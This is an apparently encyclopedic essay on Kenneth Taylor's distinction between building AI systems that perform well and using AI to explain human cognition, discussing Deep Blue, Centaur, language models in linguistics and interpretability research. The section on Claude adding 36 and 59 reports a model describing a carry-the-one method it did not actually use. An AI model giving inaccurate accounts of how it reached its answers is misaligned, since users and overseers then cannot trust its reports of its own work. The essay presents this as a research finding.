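# Kenneth Taylor's distinction between AI as engineering and AI as a science of mind

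## Taylor's essay and the two projects called AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never quite agreed on what their field is for. Some build machines that do useful work, while others write computer models to find out how people think. Bender (2026) notes that people sometimes treat the field as a branch of computer science and at other times as a joint effort with psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy. The American philosopher Kenneth Taylor distinguished the engineering project from the scientific one. He relied on this distinction on a radio programme in 2019, when he predicted that AI would wreak havoc long before anyone understood the human mind.

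Taylor (1954–2019) worked on the philosophy of language and mind. He taught at Stanford, chaired its philosophy department from 2001 to 2009, and co-hosted the radio programme Philosophy Talk. On 20 October 2019, the programme first aired *Conscious Machines*, in which he and his co-host Josh Landy interviewed the philosopher Susan Schneider. His blog post for the show, *Machine Consciousness*, followed on 21 October. He died of a heart attack on 2 December, and Boston Review published his essay "The Robots Are Coming" on 10 March 2020.

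A day later, the arts and ideas news aggregator ArtsJournal reprinted a passage from the essay as *Robots Will Change Everything* (2020). In that passage, Taylor expects machines to become able to do nearly all decently paid work, and he judges them by whether they can do a job "more efficiently and cost effectively" than a person. He doesn't discuss how the machines would do it or compare the two projects there. He compared them on air, so their definitions come from the broadcast rather than the essay.

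### The two tasks in the broadcast

The remark came in answer to a question from Landy about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!. By Landy's account, Watson answered "Picasso" when asked which museum housed certain Picasso paintings. Landy asked whether machines that make such bizarre mistakes could ever rival people in every domain. Schneider thought they could, but she saw no need to model them on the brain, and she agreed with Taylor that reverse engineering the brain was a long way off. She expected "savant systems", brilliant in some respects and deficient in others.

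Taylor replied that this was already happening. He said on Philosophy Talk that the founders of AI mistook human intelligence for intelligence itself, when it is one form among others. If we could survey 100,000 planets with intelligent life, he said, ours might not be an especially good form. He therefore distinguished the "task of reverse engineering the human mind" from the task of "just building any possible intelligence you can".

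Taylor did not name the tasks. "AI as a science of mind" is a label for the work that includes reverse engineering the mind, which means using human behaviour and the brain to work out which processes produce human thought. The phrase "reverse engineering" is a little odd here, since engineers normally reverse engineer things that other engineers designed. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, object to it as a description of what cognitive scientists do, partly because they say it is not a single method. Taylor used it loosely. Earlier in the broadcast he spoke of "figuring out how the brain produces things like consciousness or creativity or compassion", and nothing he said there commits him to a particular method.

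"AI as engineering" fits Taylor's words less exactly. "Any possible intelligence" suggests a machine that counts as intelligent by some standard, even if not by ours, and plenty of useful software would not qualify. But the example he gave later in the same conversation was a Stanford program for interpreting medical images, which he said did the job better than radiologists and which he called "not a general intelligence thing". Its performance impressed him, so it seems fair to define AI as engineering as the project of building systems that perform tasks well, by whatever internal process works.

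### What counts as success

A hospital that buys an image-reading program wants it to find diseased lungs. The program succeeds if it finds them often enough, raises few false alarms, and does so at an acceptable price and speed. It fails if it misses tumours, or if it works in one hospital but breaks down in the next. Taylor uses the same kind of standard in the Philosophy Talk blog post when he writes that AI already does some things "faster, cheaper, safer and more reliably than any human". The program's inner workings matter only through their effect on results. If it has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of the disease, that is a defect because the program will go wrong elsewhere, not because radiologists read scans differently.

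AI as a science of mind uses computational models to find out how human cognition works. Unlike in AI as engineering, the test of a program is whether it helps explain human thinking, including mistakes. Suppose a child subtracts 38 from 52 and writes 26, having taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column (8 minus 2, then 5 minus 3) instead of borrowing. A pocket calculator always returns the correct answer, 14, so it is useless as a model of the child. A program that returns 26, and from which a psychologist can predict that the same child will answer 44 to 63 minus 27, is at least a candidate explanation of how the child subtracts.

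*Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* requires an explanatory description to capture generalisations and make predictions, but concedes that this requirement "hides a minefield", because it has never been very clear what makes a description explanatory. The test for a model of the mind is therefore less definite than a hospital's test for a program that detects tumours. Failure is easier to recognise. A model fails if it fits the answers that researchers have already collected but mispredicts the next ones, or if it reaches the right answers by a route that people do not take. A program that misses tumours is no use to a hospital, but a failed model may still be worth publishing, since ruling out a process is also a finding.

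The two tests give different results most visibly when a benchmark score goes up. According to Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, a higher score may be engineering progress if people want that particular problem solved, but it is scientific progress only if researchers understand where the improvement comes from. One could add that knowing why one image classifier beats another is scientific knowledge about classifiers. It becomes knowledge about the human mind only when evidence from people shows that the same explanation holds for them.

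### Machine learning

Taylor described the Stanford program as a machine learning algorithm. Machine learning means building a system by adjusting its parameters on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The parameters are numbers, often many millions of them, that together determine the program's output for any input. At first, they produce poor guesses. Given an image, the program might guess a probability of 0.3 that the patient has pneumonia. The training procedure compares this guess with the recorded diagnosis, calculates whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and moves on to more images. Nautilus similarly describes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as adjusting the connections in its neural network during training until it reliably gives good answers.

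Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to know how a radiologist reads a scan. Nothing rules out an interest in people either. A psychologist can train a network on the answers that people actually gave, mistakes included, and then ask whether it predicts the answers of people it has not met. Machine learning is a technique, and researchers use it in both projects. (Whether a network that performs well thereby explains anything about us is a further question.)

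### Two pairs of terms that invite confusion

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980. Weak AI, in his sense, uses computers as a tool for studying the mind. For example, a researcher writes a theory of memory as a program, runs it, and checks whether it loses the items that people forget. This makes weak AI a science of mind rather than engineering, though its name can suggest otherwise.

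Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Someone could believe this and never build anything, and an engineer can sell translation software while thinking it false. Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI has no place for the engineer who wants a working product and has no opinion about minds. Later writers have made the term less clear by using it more loosely. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes "strong AI" to mean "the ability to think in the fullest sense of the word", which is something a machine might have rather than a claim about machines.

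In the Philosophy Talk blog post, Taylor calls the brain a "fancy hunk of meat" and asks why, if meat can be conscious, a collection of computer chips could not be. This does not commit him to strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle accepted that the brain is a machine but denied that running a program is enough for a mind. Taylor's question is about which materials can be conscious, so one can agree that chips could be conscious and still accept Searle's denial. Taylor also asks why anyone expects to program software to do what nobody can yet explain in the brain. That is a doubt about present knowledge and does not settle whether running a program could, in principle, be enough for a mind.

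The other pair, narrow and general AI, concerns breadth of skill. Selinger (2019), in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, describes narrow AI as performing well in discrete tasks and artificial general intelligence as able to learn across domains and think for itself. Similarly, *From So Simple a Beginning* presents narrow systems that master specific tasks as something we already have, and general intelligence as a quest. General intelligence, in the plain sense of competence across many kinds of task, can be a goal of either project. The image-reading program is narrow engineering, and the subtraction model, which is narrower still, belongs to the science of mind. Some psychologists have long wanted a single computational model that covers memory, attention and problem-solving, while companies want a single system that can do any office job.

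An AI system's breadth is separate from its purpose, though the two are easy to confuse. TechTalks' *AI, the brain, and cognitive plausibility* (2022) denies that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, is "real" AI, both because it is not cognitively plausible and because it will not solve other problems. But a machine could play chess just as Kasparov did and be useless at everything else, or it could solve many kinds of problem by methods no human brain uses. Only the complaint about plausibility bears on whether we can learn anything about human thought from Deep Blue.

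Taylor did not base the distinction on breadth. When Schneider argued on Philosophy Talk that very widespread unemployment would require flexible general intelligence, Taylor replied that it would be enough if, for each thing humans do, some AI or other did it better. On that view, a large collection of narrow systems could change the world as thoroughly as a single general one, without anyone having reverse engineered the mind.

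### The distinction before Taylor

The philosopher Samir Chopra (2014) drew nearly the same distinction five years before Taylor in *Dont be a crabby patty about AI*, a reply to a pessimistic post by the writer Fredrik deBoer. Chopra says AI has two goals, which he calls engineering and cognitive science. Engineering aims to make machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Cognitive science aims to understand human cognitive processes and replicate them "in a suitable architecture". His example of engineering is a robot that can brew a cup of tea in kitchens it has never seen. As long as the robot makes the tea, its composition and control logic do not matter. For cognitive science, the material does not matter either, so silicon will do, but the mechanism has to faithfully realise a distinctly human process.

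His illustration of that second version is less apt. He wrote that aeronautical engineers use aluminium and jet engines to realise abstract principles of flight, and that cognitive science AI attempts something similar for cognition. A commenter objected that planes do not replicate bird flight at all. Chopra replied that planes do what birds do by some of the same principles, though not in exactly the same way, and that engineers should not limit themselves to copying. This is sensible about planes, but it makes them a much better illustration of AI as engineering, where a different route to the same result is acceptable.

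Chopra and Taylor also wanted different things from the distinction. Chopra read DeBoer as complaining that statistical AI works only towards the engineering goal. He agreed that it does, but denied that this made engineering AI useless for understanding the mind. He thought the two approaches were complementary and could proceed independently, and that the successes of engineering already suggested that intelligence is many things, not one. Taylor said something similar when he described human intelligence as one form among others, but he went straight on to the havoc and, at least on air, showed less interest in what engineers might teach psychologists.

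The idea of AI as a science of mind is older than Taylor's essay, as Searle's weak AI shows. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) calls the use of AI as a theoretical tool an "older idea" that cognitive scientists should return to, and argues that current practice is making our understanding of cognition worse.

### A model built to sell

Some systems seem to belong to both projects. For example, a company might train a large language model and sell access to it, and psychologists might then give the model the reasoning problems they usually give students.

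The company was doing engineering. According to New Savanna (2025), developers found after the language model GPT-3 that they could improve performance with more data, computing power and parameters, which required money and a craft skill in scaling systems up. The blog calls the enterprise "effectively decoupled from any attempt to understand the human mind".

Whether the psychologists are doing AI as a science of mind depends on their question. They may want to know what the model can do and how it does it. Prospect's *Can machines think*, for example, asks what kinds of cognitive systems language models are, and whether we should stop assuming that human-like capability requires human-like cognition. These are good questions, but the answers are about the model, so this work is not yet AI as a science of mind. It becomes that when the psychologists treat the model as a hypothesis about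 people, by comparing its errors with the students' errors, deriving a prediction, and testing it on new students. They are then using a tool that someone else built for another purpose, as scientists often do.

Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* offers an example of what psychologists might learn from AI. A system that learns in a wide range of situations, with something like the perceptual and motor complexity of the real world, learns something fundamentally different from what a model learns in a toy setting. If the same is true of people, psychologists have a reason to distrust small models trained on simple materials.

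The same machine can therefore belong to both projects, but each has its own test of success. Suppose the model and the students all get the same trick question wrong, and the company's next release gets it right. That release is a better product for the company, but it may well give the psychologists a worse model of the students.

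## Why a machine that performs well need not explain the human mind

A radiologist and a program could agree on every scan in a hospital's archive and still have reached their answers in different ways. Taylor's distinction depends on this possibility, but he never laid out the argument for it, either on air or in his blog post. Put into premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers judge a system by how well it performs.
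2. Different processes can produce the same performance.
3. To explain the human mind, researchers have to identify the process that humans use.
4. So a machine's good performance does not, by itself, explain the human mind.

The premise about engineers is close to Taylor's own words in the Philosophy Talk blog post. The premise about different processes is a reconstruction from his remark on Philosophy Talk that human intelligence is "one form of intelligence, among others". The premise about explanation is also a reconstruction, though it fits what he says about figuring out how the brain produces consciousness or creativity. He never states the conclusion explicitly.

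### One form of intelligence among others

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that an octopus could be in pain without a brain like ours.

Taylor's remark supports this thesis only in part. His imagined survey of inhabited planets might find many kinds of intelligence, each good at different things, but the argument needs two processes that do the same job. Ordinary machines provide examples with less speculation. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2025) pairs technologies with human activities, such as the abacus with mental arithmetic and the alarm clock with the knocker-upper, who was paid to wake workers by tapping on their windows at dawn. Guest uses these pairs to argue that AI is a relationship between people and technology, but the second pair also illustrates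 the point here. An alarm clock wakes its owner as reliably as a knocker-upper did, yet its mechanism doesn't explain how the knocker-upper remembered which houses to visit.

Mistakes sometimes reveal that a machine and a person work differently. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, language models that have exceeded human performance on advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, and they may answer a question in one wording but struggle with another that means the same to a person. A student who could solve the hard problems would rarely fail like this, which is a reason to suspect that the model and the student also reach their correct answers differently. It is hardly proof, since two people who use the same method can make different mistakes.

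### Deep Blue and the grandmasters

Deep Blue supports Taylor's distinction better than he allowed when he treated it as AI hype. The machine that IBM brought to New York in 1997 could examine up to about 200 million chess positions a second, or some 36 billion per move at three minutes a move. The program generated its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines for features such as material and king safety. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose their own best move. It skipped lines that could no longer affect the choice.

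No grandmaster can search billions of positions as Deep Blue did. In work published in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud over unfamiliar positions, and found that they considered a few candidate moves and looked at dozens of positions. The best players didn't search much more widely than the good ones, but they picked better moves to search. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found part of the reason. After looking for five seconds at a position from a real game, a master could reconstruct far more of it from memory than a novice could. Most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Masters seem to recognise familiar groups of pieces, which suggest moves worth considering. Later research found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper, but recognition still lets them avoid most of the searching that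 Deep Blue did.

Kasparov and Deep Blue both looked ahead and judged the resulting positions, and grandmasters helped IBM tune the machine's judgement. Described that loosely, they used the same process. Whether two processes differ therefore depends on how much detail the description includes, and a science of mind needs a description detailed enough to predict something about people. Neither "looks ahead and judges" nor a description of Deep Blue's search predicts which three moves a grandmaster will consider, or explains why a master's memory for positions fails when the pieces are placed at random.

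Taylor gave a different account, both on air and in the Philosophy Talk blog post. He said that a software bug produced the decisive move in Deep Blue's victory, and that IBM shut the machine down to avoid revealing this to Kasparov. The blog post dates the victory to 1996.

The record supports this only in part. Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that near the end of the rematch's first game, a bug kept the program from selecting a move, so it played a random one. Kasparov still won that game. Silver suggests that he took the strange move for a sign of deep calculation and was still unsettled in the second game, when he resigned a position that analysts later thought he could have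 drawn. If that is right, the bug helped Deep Blue by unsettling Kasparov, not by improving its position on the board. Kasparov did demand the machine's records, and IBM did retire it without another match, but this was in 1997, and the bug is a poor explanation of IBM's decision.

Deep Blue is useful to Taylor's distinction because it played superb chess by means that tell us little about how Kasparov played. Taylor didn't need the story that it won by a fluke, because then there would be no good performance to misread as an explanation of the human mind.

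### A weak conclusion and a strong one

A case like Deep Blue shows that a machine can do what we do without anyone learning how we do it, because other processes can produce the same performance. It does not follow that a machine's success is no evidence at all about human thinking, since the premises leave open how often other processes produce the same performance.

How strongly a program's success suggests that it works as people do depends on how often other programs succeed. Suppose engineers try 1,000 programs on some task, that ten of these work as people do, and that nine of the ten succeed. If the task is easy and half of the other 990 succeed too, a successful program has a 9 in 504 chance of working as people do. That is just under 2 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent chance for any program before it was tested. If the task is so hard that only ten of the others succeed, the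 chance is 9 in 19, or nearly half, which is strong evidence but not proof. Success would provide no evidence at all only if humanlike programs succeeded exactly as often as the rest, and nothing in the argument implies that.

A machine can also teach us something when it does not work as people do. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) distinguishes how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism behind a phenomenon, from how-possibly explanations, which show how it could occur in principle. One of the paper's examples is a model in which the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and had each counter move unless enough of its neighbours, say a third, were of its own kind. Segregated neighbourhoods formed. Schelling did not try to show that the grid resembled a real city, but the model undermined the belief that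 segregation must come from strong racist preferences or systemic discrimination.

Language models can do the same for claims about grammar. Some linguists hold that children could not acquire complex grammar from what they hear without strong innate biases. If a model learns a grammatical pattern without such a bias, this counts against the claim that the bias is necessary, however little the model resembles a child. (It counts for less if the model needed thousands of times more text than a child hears words, as current models do.)

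Suzuki and Sugawara think that linguists who call these models irrelevant and linguists who want to replace traditional theories with them share an all-or-nothing view of explanation. The first group moves from the weak conclusion to the strong one, while the second rejects even the weak one.

Taylor needed only the weaker claim, that engineers can succeed without explaining the mind. He predicted that AI would wreak havoc before anyone understands the mind. This also requires engineers to succeed before anyone explains the mind, which is a forecast and doesn't follow from any of the premises. The forecast would be unaffected if their machines gave psychologists a few clues.

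But multiple realizability also weakens Taylor's doubt that anyone could soon program software to be conscious, since not knowing how the brain produces consciousness need not stop us from building a different process that does. The best defence of Taylor is that engineers can check whether a program finds tumours without understanding how radiologists find them, but nobody has a comparable check for consciousness. Without a theory of consciousness, engineers who tried to build it would not know when they had succeeded.

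### Hard tasks may leave few solutions

If hard tasks rule out most of the alternatives, machines that perform well may tend to work as brains do. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defended this idea in 2024 as the contravariance principle. They argued that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. Many networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

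In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this for artificial neural networks, comparing them layer by layer. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula (plus a constant) converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one for one, apart from scale. Let *d* be the number of units in a layer, and *m* the smallest number of them that any network of that design must actually use to solve the task. If two networks that solve the task are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, at least *m*/*d* of the layer's units must match individually. For example, if the task requires at least 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80 per cent of the units in two such networks must match. Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks, which have no redundant units, agree at the final layer, they also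 agree at the earlier layers, except in rare cases.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. This is the most serious challenge to the premise that different processes can produce the same performance, but the conditions are demanding. We don't know whether brains are minimal, though Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimality because it saves energy. Agreement at the final layer also requires more than equal scores, since two programs that each recognise 90 per cent of photographs may get different photographs wrong. Finally, the theorems concern only neural networks. Championship chess is a very hard task, yet Deep Blue did not come to choose moves the way Kasparov did, because its hardware allowed a kind of search that no brain could carry out.

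In practice, AI models have not steadily become more like brains as their performance has improved. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that as vision networks reached or passed human accuracy, their alignment with primate vision levelled off and in some cases got worse. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found that very different models matched human brain scans about equally well, and that even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce the pattern of relationships between brain regions.

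Some capacities may still have only one solution, and according to Meaningness, the early stages of visual processing could be among them. Even the weak conclusion would fail for such a capacity, though someone would first have to show that no other computation could produce it.

### Whether we know what needs explaining

Anyone who says that researchers must identify the process humans use assumes that we know what the process is for, and Chopra doubts that we do. He argues that if a giant lookup table and a person can both play chess and write poems, we learn something about the nature of those capacities. If statistical methods are enough for language comprehension, we should think differently about our own linguistic abilities. He adds that cognitive science "might be looking in the wrong places for the wrong things".

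Chopra is right that engineering can change the questions psychologists ask. After Deep Blue, it was harder to believe that championship chess required anything like general intelligence. But a better question still has to be answered, and what we know about how grandmasters choose moves comes from studying chess players. Deep Blue's victory did not make those studies any less necessary. Chopra's objection also assumes that machines can match human performance by different means, so it counts only against the strong conclusion, not the weak one.

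Another objection is that explaining the mind might itself be a kind of engineering. Daniel Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* recounts a debate at Tufts University in March 1978, in which Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor attacked AI while Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Chomsky conceded that human thought might come from hundreds or thousands of jerry-built gizmos, but said that psychology would then not be interesting. He thought it would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all, in which case he preferred the novelist Jane Austen's account of the mind to Schank's. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, replied that Chomsky had overlooked a third interesting possibility, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering".

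Dennett sides with Minsky. He argues that natural selection works by tinkering, so we should expect the mind to be a gadget, with elegant solutions in some places and makeshift fixes in others. If so, people who build gadgets may be good at guessing how the mind works, but a gadget that does the same job doesn't necessarily explain the human mind. Dennett says that the only way to study a mind made of odd hacks is to reverse engineer it, and he likens most AI projects to thought experiments about how things might be done.

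Convergence between machines and brains would also be less likely if the mind were a collection of gadgets. Engineers who look for the neatest solution to a hard task may well arrive at the same one as evolution, but they have little reason to arrive at the same makeshift fixes. A brain full of evolution's leftovers may not be minimal in the sense that Yamins and Nayebi's argument requires.

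## What machine learning has told researchers about human thinking

Taylor died six months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Researchers have since argued about what language models reveal about people. They were not responding to Taylor, and most have probably never read him, but their disputes still test his claim because the machines perform far better than any he knew and researchers can now examine the inner workings of some of them.

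### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur is an attempt to turn an engineering product into a model of the mind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, written out as plain text. A typical transcript contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it won. The team left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these so that the model gave a higher probability to whatever the participant actually chose.

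The team trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and averaged the scores, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56 per cent), and psychologists' own models, each specialised for one kind of experiment, scored 0.56 (about 57 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

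Predicting how new people behave in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so the team also tried new tasks. In one Psych-101 experiment, people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. When the story was about magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61 (lower is better). When a slot-machine game gained a third machine, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning, which the team had kept out of the training data.

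The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur could do things that no person could. According to Science (2025), they found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. The model can copy out the digits because they all stay in the text it is processing, and it produces a reaction time by writing a number. Bowers and colleagues object, in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, that the model lacks the most basic mechanical limits of human cognition.

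A less obvious failure appears when Centaur has no human choices to follow. In the main tests, it sees everything a person has chosen so far and predicts only the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this can flatter a poor model. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the odds swap after 50 turns. The rule "same again" predicts most of a sensible player's choices, since the player rarely switches, but a program that plays by that rule will never adapt to the swap. When Centaur played by itself it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Plain Llama had predicted the choices less accurately, yet it adapted more. (The standard of comparison here was simulated choices from a textbook learning model, not human players.)

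Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and were satisfied with the result. In one test, a game that gives players either one free turn or six, people explore more when they have six. Centaur scored about as well as people, averaging 54.1 points against their 52.8, and seemed to explore to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more turns. Both findings can be true, because average scores can match even when the patterns of choices differ. The effect of having more turns matters more than the score, since psychologists designed the game to reveal it.

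Two studies from 2026 add to the doubts, though neither is decisive. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When only the sequence of past choices was left, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, and suggest that one may be how often people repeat their choices. But Centaur predicted best with the original text intact, so it was using more than those cues. The J test is also a little unfair, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and a transcript in which the person keeps pressing other keys is good evidence that the person is ignoring the order.

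In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave five other language models some reference material about the spaceship task. None had the extra training on Psych-101, yet some came close to Centaur's fit. Da Pelo and colleagues do not treat the results as directly comparable, because they had to estimate probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, whereas Binz's team read them directly from the model. If the comparison holds up, a good fit on this task is less unusual than it seemed.

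### Whether a prediction is an explanation

Even if Centaur passed all these tests, it might still explain nothing. Radboud University, where several of the critics work, has published a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory of the mind should rule out some kinds of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows for people who remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict the behavior of such people as readily as that of real ones, if anyone had the data. They also note that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. That somewhat overstates the problem, because Centaur's developers adjusted only the parameters they had added, but even those outnumber the choices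 by about ten to one.

Binz and colleagues do not claim that Centaur is a finished theory. Their best reply to the critics is a small case study, in which people had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what one participant was doing. According to its description, the participant counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. The team turned this into a formula, which fitted people's choices better than the rules in the original study but much worse than Centaur did (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

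The team then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but a more reliable expert's support. So the team replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average. The new formula scored 71.7, about as well as Centaur.

The explanation here is the formula, which is short and which any psychologist can test on new people. Centaur only helped the team find where their first attempt went wrong. This supports the weak conclusion, that a machine's success does not by itself explain the mind, in an unusually demanding case, since Centaur was trained specifically to match people. It counts against the strong conclusion, that such success is no evidence about human thinking, because Centaur's predictions were evidence that the first formula had left something out.

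### What a language model can show about children

To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had heard only simple questions might reasonably guess that the first "is" should move, but children hardly ever make this mistake. Noam Chomsky argued that this is because children are born ready to look for phrases rather than count words.

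In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach because they become fluent without anyone building grammar into them. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that children need several orders of magnitude less data than the models do, and that the problem had always been to explain how children learn from so little. They compared what language models reveal about the human language faculty to what aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. They also said that a scientific theory must provide an interpretable explanation, which a language model does not.

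By a common rough estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), on the order of 100,000 times as much.

If a model trained on trillions of words gets the "is" rule right, the much smaller amount of language a child hears might still not be enough to learn it, because trillions of words will include many of the rare sentences that settle the matter. A failure could be more informative, because a model that still got the rule wrong after so much text would probably lack something that children have.

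Smaller models allow a fairer test of linguistic hypotheses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that models can be useful for this if researchers train them in plausible conditions and examine them carefully. In a 2024 study of this kind, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on about as many words as a child hears. They also trained models on text they had altered, for example by shuffling the words or putting the tense marking four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. This was evidence against Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as readily as possible ones.

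*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes another pair of experiments. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on the order of the words instead of the phrases. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on phrases. The difference must therefore have come from how the networks learned rather than from the data.

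That result shows that a network can find the right rule without innate grammar, even when the examples also fit other rules. But it also shows that a network is not a blank slate, because its design and training objective favour some rules over others. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, compares a network's architecture to what Chomsky called the language acquisition device, which is whatever children are born with that lets them learn a language. On this view, the architecture might express a theory of language learning, though Chesi does not think that successful models refute Chomsky's theory.

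Futrell and Mahowald proposed a middle position in 2025, and in the 2026 paper they answer the commentaries on it. They hold that language models "do not replace linguistic theories" but can serve as model systems, which show how a learner might acquire and represent grammar and so suggest hypotheses about the brain. Some commentators welcomed this position. Others thought it only looked moderate, and Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz called the pair's centrism "an illusion".

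Futrell and Mahowald give a partly convincing reply to critics who argue that models trained on strings of words can capture only the statistics of strings. They point out that children learn from sound, yet nobody concludes that children can represent only sound. They also cite experiments in which researchers found grammatical structure inside models and changed the models' output by altering that structure. But they accept that these structures do not always generalise as people's do, and that linguistic theory still describes human competence better than any model does.

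Philip Resnik, in one commentary on their work, and Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, in another, raised a different objection, that a model can match what people do with a sentence without going through the same steps. This objection restates the weak conclusion, and the reply doesn't overturn it. The experiments on question-making and altered English do undermine the strong conclusion, because they change how plausible it is that children need particular innate constraints.

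### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most of the argument about Centaur relies on its behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its calculations with a network that was easier to interpret, made of "features", each tending to become active for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others, then suppressed some of them in the original model to check that its output changed as expected.

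Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how a model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model never carried a 1. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anyone who judged the model by its answer and this explanation would have wrongly concluded that it adds the way schoolchildren do. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

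This example calls for caution. Anthropic itself says the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. Researchers studying other language models have also described addition differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of separate rules of thumb, while Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represented numbers on a helix and added them much like turning the hand of a clock. The models may differ, or the methods may pick out different parts of the same process.

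The two paths are also less alien than they might seem. People reject a wildly wrong sum faster than a slightly wrong one, which suggests that they too judge the rough size of an answer separately from working it out. People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In an experiment from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, and almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them.

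The addition example supports the weak conclusion more directly than Deep Blue does, because researchers could compare the model's steps with its own description of its method. It is barely relevant to the argument that hard tasks force machines and brains to converge, since adding two small numbers is easy and there are many ways to do it. On the strong conclusion, the example gives psychologists a hypothesis about mental arithmetic, but only experiments on people can test it.

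### Tools for building theories

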